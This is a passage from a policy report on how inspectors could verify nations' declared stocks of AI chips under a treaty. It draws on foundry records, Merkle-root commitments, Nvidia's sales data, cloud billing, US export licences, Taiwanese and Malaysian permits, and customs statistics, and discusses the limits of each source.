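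If only 1 percent of the entries are false, the same 60 checks have a 45 percent chance of finding at least one, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to reach 95 percent. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false entry they examine. If they recognise only four out of five, the chance in the first case falls from 95 to 91 percent.

The company that keeps the records must not be able to choose the sample. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) propose a way to prevent this in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. They designed it mainly for private collections of AI test questions. The owner first registers a digital fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A public source of random numbers then selects the items that the owner must reveal. If the owner altered an item after registering it, its fingerprint would no longer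 match.

An owner who can secretly repeat the draw is more likely to get a sample with no bad items. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad, a single sample of 100 has a 35 percent chance of containing none of them. With five secret attempts, the chance that at least one sample looks clean rises to 88 percent. A treaty body would therefore have to make sure that each supplier registers only one version of its records.

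Even a fair sample of the supplier's list cannot reveal sales that the supplier left out. Karamuk and colleagues note the same limit in their own method, which can show the quality of the registered items but not that the list is complete.

Comparing records cannot show where a chip is now. If an invoice from 2025 matched the delivery note and the payment, inspectors would know that the sale took place, but the buyer could have resold the chip the following week without making any of those documents false. To find out where the chip is, inspectors would have to ask the present owner to produce it, then check its serial number.

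## Records kept by chip factories, chip designers, server makers and cloud providers

Inspectors can use a serial number read off a chip in a data centre only if someone has already recorded where the chip came from and who bought it. Factories keep such records to trace faults, sellers to get paid, and cloud providers to bill their customers, but none of them tracks a chip through its whole life.

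### Wafers, dies and chip identifiers

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, counts wafers and the dies cut from them, the pieces of silicon that become processors. Output depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each. It gets 420,000 working dies at a yield of 70 percent and 480,000 at 80 percent. Without the foundry's test log, inspectors would have to guess the yield and could easily be wrong by 60,000 dies.

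Even with the log, they would have to convert dies into AI chips. Nvidia's B200 joins two large dies in one package, so 480,000 of those dies make at most 240,000 B200s. One die design can also be used in products of very different speeds. Nvidia used the same design for the H100 and for the H20, a slower version for the Chinese market that counts as only about 0.15 H100e. A batch of 100,000 such dies could add between 15,000 and 100,000 H100e to the world's stock, depending on which product Nvidia later uses them in.

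Foundries can also mark each die. IEEE-USA InSight describes the Electronic Chip ID (ECID), a small register on the die that holds the die's place of manufacture, wafer number and position on the wafer. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a non-AI chip into which the company writes a 64-bit number during the first test. The number is made up of the production lot, the wafer and two coordinates. According to SC Magazine, such identifiers are "far from universal" but have caught on in complex devices such as processors.

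An identifier on a die is hard to use once the die is inside a server, unless someone has recorded which dies went into which package and which packages went onto which board. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes an industry standard for recording this, from the wafer to the finished circuit board. The standard provides a common format, but companies would still have to agree to share their records.

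A foundry usually loses track of a chip soon after shipping it. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC told investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and for what. The Taipei Times (2025) pointed out that this statement came a few months after AI chips made by TSMC were found to have reached Huawei, which is under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

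There seems to be no public information on how long TSMC keeps its test logs. US export rules require exporters to keep their records for five years, which is less than the working life of some AI chips. An exporter that shipped A100s in 2020 may already have discarded the paperwork. A treaty could require suppliers to keep records for longer, but they would have to start before it enters into force for inspectors to reconstruct opening balances.

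### A public fingerprint of TSMC's chip list

If TSMC has a complete list of its AI chips, inspectors will want to know that nobody has altered it. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposes a cheap way to make changes visible without publishing the list. It uses a Merkle tree, a method of condensing a long list into one short string of characters:

1. TSMC writes one line for each die, containing its identifier.
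2. A hash function turns each line into a digital fingerprint of fixed length, from which nobody can feasibly work out the line.
3. TSMC joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one fingerprint is left. This is the Merkle root.
4. TSMC publishes the root, and publishes a new one each time it adds a batch of chips.

Years later, an inspector might find a chip, read its identifier and ask TSMC to prove that it was on the list. TSMC would supply the chip's line and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree, about 20 for a list of a million chips. The inspector would hash these together and compare the result with the published root. If someone had changed or deleted the line after publication, TSMC could not produce a proof that matched.

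Web browsers already use the same technique to check website certificates, and a public system has logged more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. TSMC would need to add a secret random number to each line before fingerprinting it, because die identifiers follow a regular pattern. Without that number, an inspector who received the fingerprint of a neighbouring line could try possible identifiers until one matched.

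Cankaya worries that smugglers could recruit an employee to erase chips from TSMC's database. He points to three people whom Taiwanese authorities detained in August 2025 on suspicion of stealing secrets about TSMC's most advanced process. This is indirect evidence, because someone can photograph a screen without having permission to change a database. He argues more convincingly that if TSMC published a root now, before any government had much to gain from a false list, both Washington and Beijing would have more reason to trust it later.

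The proposal assumes that the list exists. Cankaya infers this from the ECID standard, which is over ten years old, and from a factory's need to trace faults. He cites no statement from TSMC, and although his title makes the claim without qualification, he writes "in all likelihood" in the text. The inference is plausible for processors this valuable, but TSMC would have to confirm it and say which years the list covers.

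A Merkle root also doesn't show how many entries the list has. Cankaya would let TSMC keep the size of each batch secret, so inspectors who needed a total would have to see the list. He suggests that TSMC could show it to inspectors with security clearance. They could then recompute the root from the list and confirm that it matches the one TSMC committed to.

Like the sampling method of Karamuk and colleagues, the root would not reveal chips that were never on the list. Cankaya considers such omissions far-fetched for chips already made, because TSMC would have had to hide them before governments cared. That reasoning does not apply to batches made after a treaty begins, when a government might press a factory to leave some off the list. Inspectors would discover the omission only if they came across one of the missing chips.

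Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* warns that people can copy or tamper with chip IDs unless the design prevents it. Cankaya thinks this would be difficult on a large scale, because the factory stores an ECID by blowing microscopic fuses that nobody can restore. Someone could ruin an identifier by blowing more fuses, but writing a chosen number would mean opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam. Inspectors can read an ECID without opening the package, but they need access to test pins on the circuit board. This may mean taking a server out of service, which is a reason to check a sample of chips rather than all of them.

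Cankaya acknowledges that the commitment establishes what TSMC made but not where the chips went, which is harder to determine. He mentions a possible extension in which every company that handles a chip adds a digital signature when passing it on. Until companies do that, inspectors have to ask the sellers where the chips went.

### Nvidia's customers and the location of its chips

Chip designers know which products they sold, to whom and when. Nvidia puts serial numbers on its AI chips, and its warranty and software-support staff may hear from later owners. These contacts can reveal that a chip has an unexpected owner or is in an unexpected country. But they cover only owners who ask for help, and someone with smuggled chips has good reason not to contact Nvidia.

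A designer's sales also differ from a foundry's output over the same period. Nvidia reported stocks of $9.2 billion in finished goods and $9.9 billion in unfinished goods on 26 April 2026. Some distributors may return part of what they buy, so inspectors would have to subtract returns as well.

The published accounts give sales in dollars by region, and are a poor substitute for shipment records. In *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where the customer has its headquarters, and warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. It reported $42.3 billion from customers based in Taiwan, many of which build servers for others. It estimated that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The accounts may therefore list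 under Taiwan as much as $32 billion of equipment meant for customers in those two regions.

Nvidia adopted this method during that year. It had previously used the billing address. The table compares the two methods for the year to January 2025. The figures for the older method come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*.

| Region | By billing address ($ billion) | By customer's headquarters ($ billion) |
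|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Revenue attributed to Singapore fell from $23.7 billion to an unspecified share of a $4.4 billion total, and revenue attributed to China rose by almost half, although no chips moved. Neither column shows how many chips a country received.

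In the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia shipped no data-centre chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, to China, but it reported $4.6 billion of revenue from customers headquartered there. Gaming and other products outside data centres brought in only $6.4 billion worldwide, so Chinese firms probably bought some data-centre equipment too. They may have installed it abroad, built it into servers for resale, as Lenovo does, or bought networking gear. Inspectors would need shipment records to tell which.

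Revenue is also an imprecise guide to the number of chips sold, because it includes other products. Of Nvidia's $193.7 billion in data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026, $31.4 billion came from networking equipment. Audits test whether the revenue is real, not where the chips are, and even the revenue figures can be disputed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to media reports in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. It came to light at about the same time as CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026), which concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company.

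A treaty body would therefore want the shipment ledger behind the accounts, with the model, serial number, buyer and delivery address of every chip. Even the ledger would often show only the first buyer. Three direct customers accounted for 54 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Its direct customers include cloud companies, server makers and distributors, and the last two sell to other buyers. Nvidia calls its figure for revenue from these later buyers "an estimation", based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. If the seller has to estimate who its final customers are, inspectors could not reliably identify them from its ledger alone.

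### Server makers and distributors

Server makers are best placed to help inspectors trace chips further, because inspectors could in principle use their build records to match a chip on Nvidia's list with a machine in a particular data centre.

Servers match their build records less closely over time, because technicians replace faulty chips, sometimes with spares from another machine, and owners strip old servers for parts. An eight-chip server with two replaced chips will no longer match its build record, even though nobody has hidden anything. Repair records would explain the difference if the owner used the manufacturer's service, but not if a local workshop did the work.

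Inspectors can also lose track of who is using the chips at the same stage. Suppose Nvidia sells 8,000 chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells 1,000 servers containing them to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells 600 servers to a bank in Indonesia and 400 to a dealer, who resells them. For these chips, Nvidia's ledger lists only the server maker, and the server maker's ledger lists only the distributor. Inspectors need the distributor's books to find the bank, and the dealer's books to find who bought the 3,200 chips in the other 400 servers.

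Small dealers are the weak point in this chain because they may keep poor records or go out of business, and inspectors may need the books of hundreds of them to account for the final sales. If inspectors cannot get those books, they should record the 3,200 chips as sold to Singapore with an unknown destination. Counting them as part of Singapore's stock would make an honest declaration by its government look false.

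### Cloud bills and customer identity

Cloud providers keep detailed records of how the chips in their data centres are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists chip type, network layout, power draw and chip-hours among the data that providers already collect for billing and other business purposes. It rates this source as usable today.

A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a customer billed for 7.2 million chip-hours used 10,000 chips on average. The bill alone would not show whether the customer used 10,000 chips all month or 20,000 for half of it. A treaty would have to specify whether to count average use, peak use or use on a fixed date. A customer could avoid a count on a fixed date by ending its contract the day before and signing a new one the day after.

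Each cloud provider's billing records cover only its own services. A customer who wants to avoid a reporting threshold of 5,000 chips can rent 4,000 from each of three providers, and none of the three will see anything unusual. Chips that an organisation owns and runs itself don't appear in cloud billing records.

Bills also name the account holder, who may be acting for someone else. A US executive order of 2023 imposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes stricter checks for chip buyers, in which sellers use specialised software to search company filings for hidden owners. Avellar judges that this works well before a sale but cannot serve as continuous monitoring. Sellers could also compare a customer's stated purpose with its known line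 of business, and would then question an order for 5,000 AI chips from a furniture company. Avellar suggests that cloud providers could do the same if US export rules came to cover cloud access.

For a treaty, the main weakness of customer checks is coordination between providers. Each provider can identify its own customers, but someone has to add up what a customer rents from all of them, including those in countries with looser rules. A treaty body could do this only if all providers identified customers in the same way and reported to it.

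### Whose computing power counts

Better records also cannot settle which country rented chips should count towards. In an invented example, a company from Singapore owns a data centre with 20,000 H100e in Johor, Malaysia, and rents all of it to a Chinese company. Another 90,000 H100e count towards Malaysia, 85,000 towards Singapore and 2 million towards China, whichever rule is used. The top tier begins at 100,000 H100e.

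| Rule for assigning chips | Malaysia | Singapore | China | States in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 110,000 | 85,000 | 2,000,000 | China, Malaysia |
| Ownership | 90,000 | 105,000 | 2,000,000 | China, Singapore |
| Use | 90,000 | 85,000 | 2,020,000 | China |

One data centre puts Malaysia in the top tier under the first rule, Singapore under the second and neither under the third. China's tier is the same under all three. If the treaty let each state choose its own rule, Malaysia could assign the chips to the user and China could assign them to the territory, and nobody would declare them. If they made the opposite choices, both would declare them and the world total would be 20,000 too high.

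A treaty that assigned data centres by the nationality of their operator would move a large part of the world's computing power to the United States' total. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information up to the third quarter of 2024 to examine 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment.

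The estimate is rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity and could not identify an operator for 36 percent of that investment. The American share was three-quarters of the investment with a known operator. The operator may also be a different company from the owner of the building or the owner of the chips, so a treaty that referred only to "ownership" would be open to dispute.

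Counting chips by territory is the most practical rule for the annual balance, because import records give a location and inspectors can go there and count. But a state just below the threshold could stay there indefinitely by renting more computing power abroad. Counting chips by who uses them would prevent this and come closer to measuring what a state can do with AI, but it would depend on cloud records and have to deal with idle chips and contracts that last only a few hours. The treaty could combine the two rules by assigning chips to tiers by territory and requiring a separate return of computing power rented abroad. Inspectors could then check the territorial return against import records and the rental return against cloud records.

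### Registries and location checks

A central registry like the one Scher and Thiergart proposed would link the companies' separate records. The buyer and seller should both have to confirm each sale. Otherwise, a seller could remove chips from its account by naming a buyer who never received them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such a registry as feasible in the near term, needing engineering work but no fundamental research.

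The registry would still rely on what owners report, but software could test a chip's reported location. A trusted server would send the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since network delays could have caused it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security hardware that could support this test.

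In the example above, this check could show that the 20,000 H100e were not in China. It would have trouble showing that they were in Malaysia rather than Singapore, because only a narrow strait separates Johor from Singapore. Countries that assign computing power by territory would need an address, and sometimes a visit, for chips near a border.

Avellar notes that the method also gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they have to be running and connected to respond. Dealers can divert chips most easily at those stages. She suggests using the signal as a first alert and following up anomalies with a video inspection or a visit. Video costs less than a visit, but an operator could stage the scene or generate it with AI. Independent auditors could carry out the checks, although the US government has no system for accrediting them yet.

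Avellar designed these methods to enforce American export controls. She thinks they could later help monitor international agreements, and that using them now would be a good test. Export controls are an easier setting than a treaty in one respect, because the US government can make location reports a condition of sale. A government that wanted to hide its own chips could disconnect them, but inspectors would then know which chips had stopped reporting and could look for them.

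### Chips made in China

Outsiders hold no such records for the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei is the best-known designer, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes processors for it. A Merkle root from TSMC would not include these chips, and Nvidia's ledger would show at most that a Chinese customer had stopped buying. Foreign records cover a smaller share of China's stock as it imports fewer chips. In November 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from computing products for Chinese data centres in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

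Public information about Chinese data centres does not fill the gap. Richardson and colleagues found that their data were especially incomplete for projects in China, and that some states deliberately under-report their computing projects.

Foreign companies supplied much of the machinery in Chinese chip factories, and outsiders can use their sales and service records to put a ceiling on how many wafers a plant could process. But a plant that makes both phone and AI processors can shift production between them, and the yield is unknown. If the ceiling is 20,000 wafers, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 20 percent, the plant could produce 240,000 working AI dies by using all its wafers for AI chips, or 60,000 by using a quarter of them.

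Errors of this size would not change China's tier, because China would be in the top tier on any plausible count. They would matter a great deal if the treaty capped each state's stock or set quotas as a share of it. They could also affect smaller states. If Huawei sold 15,000 H100e to a country that had declared 90,000, American and Taiwanese records would not show the sale, and inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records or the buyer's.

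China could reduce the doubt without disclosing all its records. SMIC, like TSMC, could publish Merkle roots, which would commit it to a list of chip identifiers without revealing the list. Inspectors could then check any Chinese chip they found abroad, and a missing identifier would show that the list was incomplete. This test would not catch chips in a secret Chinese data centre, because nobody would read their identifiers.

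### Confidentiality

Suppliers outside China also have reasons to keep their customers' orders secret. In September 2021, during a chip shortage that had stopped car production lines, the US Department of Commerce asked chip makers, their customers and intermediaries to voluntarily provide information on stocks, demand and deliveries. TSMC submitted three documents but said it had disclosed no "customer-specific information" (Caixin Global, 2021).

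Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned that the government had "other tools" if companies did not answer the request, according to Gadgets 360 (2021). Taiwan's government said it would support its firms against "unreasonable requests". The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chip producer. It published some of the main results as medians, including that buyers' median demand was as much as 17 percent higher than in 2019.

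Medians were enough to understand a shortage, but to test a state's declaration, inspectors would need to know who bought how many chips. TSMC withheld that information even from the government of its most important market. Totals for each country would usually be less sensitive than individual orders. But if one company buys nearly all of a country's AI chips, the total would show competitors roughly how many that company is buying and how fast it is expanding.

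Suppliers could instead give each country's total to inspectors who are bound to secrecy, and let them check a random sample of the orders behind it. The other parties would receive only the result of comparing the total with the country's declaration. This would protect customers reasonably well, but a state accused of a false declaration would probably ask to see the evidence, and the inspectors would need the supplier's permission to show it.

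Cloud records also raise a conflict of laws. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to hand over data on request, wherever the companies store it. The US government could therefore obtain an American provider's records from a data centre in Malaysia, and the Chinese government could obtain a Chinese provider's. Malaysia has authority over the site but might have to ask a foreign company for the customer list. A treaty body would have no right to the list unless the parties wrote that right into the treaty and changed their privacy and trade-secret laws to match.

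## Export licences and customs statistics

A company that needs an export licence has to name its buyer, whereas TSMC could decline to tell Washington who its customers were. Licensing offices therefore hold some of the information that suppliers will not publish. Customs authorities usually know less about each shipment, but they cover nearly everything that crosses a border.

### From application to delivery

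The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. An application shows what an exporter wants to sell and to whom, and an approval shows the most the government will let it sell. Only a record made at or after shipment shows that anything left the factory or warehouse.

Applications to sell AI chips to China are especially detailed. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of the H200 and comparable or slower chips to Chinese buyers, and began judging them case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the applicant to state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and peak power use. The applicant must also list remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China or seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test every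 shipment in the United States before export, but may test only a sample of the chips. These tests would help a treaty body avoid conversion errors, because someone other than the seller has confirmed the model's speed.

The same rule limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received. If those customers had received 600,000 H200s, the ceiling would be 300,000. This gives inspectors an upper limit on deliveries, but the actual number may be far lower given the weak Chinese demand that Bessent described.

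Approvals can also greatly exceed deliveries. Over about five months from November 2020, BIS approved 188 licences, worth more than $41 billion, for suppliers of the Chinese foundry SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS approved billions worth of export licenses for suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). SMIC's revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion, so it could have bought only a fraction of the approved goods. BIS stressed that approved applications "do not represent actual shipments".

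An exporter may ship fewer chips than its licence allows for ordinary reasons. A US licence normally lasts four years, and the buyer may cancel or spread out its orders. Exporters may also request more than they expect to sell, to avoid applying again. BIS told Export Compliance Daily (2024) that the values on licences are exporters' "good faith estimates". If a licence allowed 20,000 chips and the exporter shipped 6,000, inspectors who counted the approved quantity as imports would wrongly suspect the importing state of hiding 14,000.

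Checking actual shipments would require the export filings. American exporters file a declaration that includes a licence code, the destination, the type of goods and their value, according to *Analysis of Data for Exports Regulated by the Department of Commerce* (2006), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Matching the filings with licences would show how much of each licence the exporter had used.

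But these filings cover only goods that leave the United States, and manufacturers assemble many AI servers in Taiwan and ship them directly to customers elsewhere. US law can require a licence for such a shipment because the chips rely on American technology, but the goods don't pass through US customs. H200s for China are an exception because they first go to the United States for the laboratory test. US records of their sale should therefore be better than those for a faster chip sold from Taiwan to Malaysia.

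An export filing shows only that the goods left the country. To confirm delivery, inspectors would need the importing country's customs record, a receipt from the buyer or a visit to the site.

Outsiders can see very little of this material. US law keeps licence files confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. *BIS best data practices part 2*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the published totals do not show what share of licences is for highly sensitive goods. BIS had not yet published its reports for 2024 and 2025 when Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) described a backlog in the licensing office. A treaty body would need access to the files themselves. The number of files should be manageable, at least for H200-class sales to China, because BIS expected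 its January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### The US rule of November 2026

Until recently, most sales of AI chips to South-East Asia generated no licence records. An earlier rule would have required licences worldwide, but the US government never enforced it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally withdrew that rule and introduced a narrower licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others.

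The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, which helps inspectors trace resales. A Singapore distributor that sells servers to a local dealer, for example, now needs a licence for that sale too, so inspectors could get the dealer's name from the licence file even if the distributor kept poor records. But there will be no file if the seller ignores the rule, and a chip that stays with its present owner does not need a new licence. The files are therefore of little use for checking the stock that each country held before November 2026.

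Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence for chips they receive in the five countries if the exporter files reports. Monthly reporting began on 1 December 2026, according to the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). These reports could matter as much as the licences, because American companies account for much of the investment in data centres abroad. If the reports give the model, number and address of the chips, inspectors could enter those details directly in the account. The reports would also cover actual shipments, while a licence file may cover only planned ones.

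A separate control concerns data centres that rent out computing power. It applies anywhere in the world when a seller knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, or to their foreign subsidiaries. D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, and it includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP. Converted into H100s, this is:

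12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. The same threshold corresponds to about 2,400 of the older A100s, or 333 B200s.

Before this control, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia without anyone applying for a licence, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Data centres that already provided more computing power than the threshold must now obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Their applications could help a treaty body estimate how much computing power Chinese companies were already renting abroad, which import records cannot show.

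Operators can avoid the control by spreading chips across unlinked sites, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share their work. An operator with ten unlinked sites could rent out 700 H100s at each, or 7,000 altogether, without reaching the threshold. Computing power used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, does not need a licence either. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), this exemption applies only if the computing power is used exclusively for that purpose, and it depends on reporting.

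The table shows how the rules apply to some possible sales and rentals. In every row, the chips are advanced enough to fall under the controls. Unless noted, the buyer has no Chinese parent company and serves no large Chinese customers.

| Sale or rental | US licence needed? | Other US record |
|---|---|---|
| H200s from the United States to a company in China | Yes | Laboratory test and export filing |
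| Servers from Taiwan to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | No US export filing |
| Servers from Taiwan to an American company in Malaysia | No | Exporter's report |
| Resale between two Malaysian companies in Malaysia | Yes | No US export filing |
| Servers from Taiwan to a Japanese company in Japan | No | None under these rules |
| Servers for a Japanese data centre that rents 1,000 H100e to a Chinese company | Yes, if the seller knows | No US export filing |
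| The same data centre, renting out 500 H100e | No | None under these rules |
| Sale between two companies in the United States | No | None under these rules |
| Chinese-made chips sold by Huawei to a company in Brazil | Usually no | None |

Whether a chip sale needs a licence can depend as much on the buyer's nationality as on its location. Guidance issued in May 2026 confirmed that subsidiaries of companies based in D:5 countries or Macau need a licence wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). Chip purchases by a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan therefore leave a licence record, unlike purchases by a Japanese-owned company there.

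Which sales need a licence can also change from year to year. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of a country group whose members generally need licences for AI chips and into a more favoured group. Sales to Emirati buyers therefore no longer appear to need a licence on the basis of destination. If licences fell to zero after such a change, inspectors could wrongly conclude that sales had stopped, so they would have to keep a history of the rules alongside the licence data.

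American licence files would thus be most complete for countries that the US government distrusts, and nearly empty for the United States itself and many of its allies. A treaty that relied on them would check some members' declarations much more strictly than others'.

### Permits in Taiwan and Malaysia

Taiwan's records could fill some of the gaps, because so many AI servers ship from there. Under its Foreign Trade Act, exporters need a permit for listed "strategic high-tech commodities" and for other goods bound for a company on the government's restricted list, to which Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. Inspectors could compare these permits with American licences for the same sale. A permit only shows that an export was allowed, so they would also need the customs declaration that the exporter filed when it used the permit.

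Taiwan's rules also provide for a delivery verification certificate, which an importer can obtain after the goods arrive if the exporting country asks for one. A treaty could make these certificates compulsory for AI chips. The importing government would then confirm each arrival when it happened, before it knew what total it might later want to declare. It could still certify an arrival that never happened, but it would need a separate false certificate for each shipment.

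In July 2025, Malaysia introduced permits for the export, re-export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to EconoTimes, citing the trade ministry. Transshipped goods move through a third country on the way to their destination, while goods in transit pass through without entering the local market. The permits could provide the re-export figure for a tally of Malaysia's chips.

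Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that the country did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips and had asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, but its regulators and customs officers lack complete records of which ones buy from Nvidia.

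Declarations under a treaty are harder to verify when a government relies on foreign sales records to count its own chips. If Malaysia had to declare its AI chips, it would need those records to prepare the figure. The other parties would have to check the declaration against records from the same source, so any error in them would appear on both sides. An understated figure might also be an honest mistake. Malaysia could avoid both problems by requiring data centres to register their chips before it sees the American sales records, then comparing the two.

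### AI chips in the tariff codes

Customs declarations could reveal imports that no licensing office knows about. Nearly every trading country classifies goods by the Harmonized System, a list of product codes that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first six digits of each code mean the same thing in every country that uses the system. AI chips have no six-digit code of their own, and the right code depends on how far a manufacturer has built them into a computer.

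| Code | Goods covered | AI products that may appear there | Other products that may appear there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Accelerator cards | Control and adapter units |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards | Motherboards, computer cases |
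| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | AI chips not yet on a board | Phone processors, simple microcontrollers |

One chip can appear under several customs codes. Taiwan might export it as an integrated circuit, import it back on a board, and export it again in a server. Inspectors who added up the exports under all four codes would count the chip more than once.

The codes also use different measures of quantity. The World Customs Organization recommends counting computers and integrated circuits but weighing computer parts. Some national codes require only a value. A country's statistics might therefore show 500 servers, 40 tonnes of parts and $200 million of other equipment, with no common unit for adding them up.

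Average prices help a little in estimating how many imported machines are AI servers. Suppose a country imports 10,000 machines under code 8471.50 for $500 million, and AI servers with eight chips cost $300,000 each. If the other machines cost $8,000 on average, about 1,440 of the imports are AI servers, containing about 11,500 chips. If the others cost $25,000, only about 910 are AI servers, containing about 7,300 chips. These prices are invented, but even with real prices, a moderate error in the price of ordinary servers would change the estimate by thousands of chips.

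Countries can add their own digits to customs codes to separate AI chips from other goods. The United States moved towards this in January 2026, when it put a 25 percent tariff on a class of AI chips that includes the H200. It defined the class by processing performance and memory bandwidth, so customs officers now have to apply the kind of technical test that a treaty would need. But the class leaves out many AI chips, and the tariff has broad exemptions, including for chips used in American data centres.

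A shared code would be better than a national one, because the two sides of a trade can compare their figures only if both separate the same goods. Revisions of the Harmonized System usually come every five or six years, and the next takes effect in January 2028. Treaty members could agree sooner to add digits to the code for chips above a certain TPP, and to record the number of chips and the model number. Serial numbers could go into a separate file.

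Even a precise customs code is reliable only if the goods are described honestly. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the paperwork described as "computer components". They were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about 735,000 ringgit each (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Such a false description would move servers from the statistics for computers to those for parts, where the number of units might not be recorded.

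### Comparing the exporter's and the importer's reports

When goods cross a border legally, customs authorities on both sides normally record them. Statisticians call the paired records mirror statistics. If Taiwan reports exporting 1,000 AI servers to a country that reports importing 700, inspectors have a reason to ask about the other 300. They also have to rule out several causes unrelated to hidden chips.

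Exporters usually report the value of goods at the point of departure, while importers add the cost of transport and insurance. The International Monetary Fund long assumed that this raised the importer's figure by 10 percent, then lowered its assumption to 6 percent. The difference should be much smaller for AI servers. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so air freight at $10 per kilogram would add $1,300, or 0.4 percent of a $300,000 price. Transport costs therefore could not explain a 6 percent gap.

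**Timing.** Shipping delays can put the two reports of one sale in different years, as in the earlier example of rising monthly shipments.

United Nations guidelines recommend that importing countries record the partner country as the place where goods were made, and that exporting countries record it as the last known destination. If Malaysia buys a Taiwanese server from a Singapore warehouse, Malaysia records an import from Taiwan, while Singapore records an export to Malaysia. Some countries also record the country of consignment, from which the goods were dispatched, which makes the two records easier to match.

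**Re-exports and transit.** Singapore and Hong Kong are entrepôts, trading centres that import goods and re-export many of them. Their statistics normally include goods that a local company imports and then re-exports, but not goods that only change planes there, even if the exporter named the entrepôt as the destination. Merchants use these routes for lawful reasons such as frequent flights, cheap storage and the chance to combine orders.

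Some countries count goods as imports when they enter a free zone, an area where importers can delay or avoid customs duties. Others count them only when they leave the zone for the local market. In those countries, a server could run for years in a free-zone data centre without appearing in import statistics.

Statistical offices may suppress a figure or move it into a general category if it would reveal one company's business. This is most likely when a single company imports nearly all of a country's AI servers, and a missing figure would then do the most to weaken the check on declared computing power.

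Matching figures can also be misleading. GAO notes that the United States uses Canada's import data as its own record of exports to Canada, so the two countries' figures for that trade would agree even if Canadian customs had missed a shipment. Inspectors would have to find out how each country compiles its figures before treating two reports as independent.

### Research on missing imports

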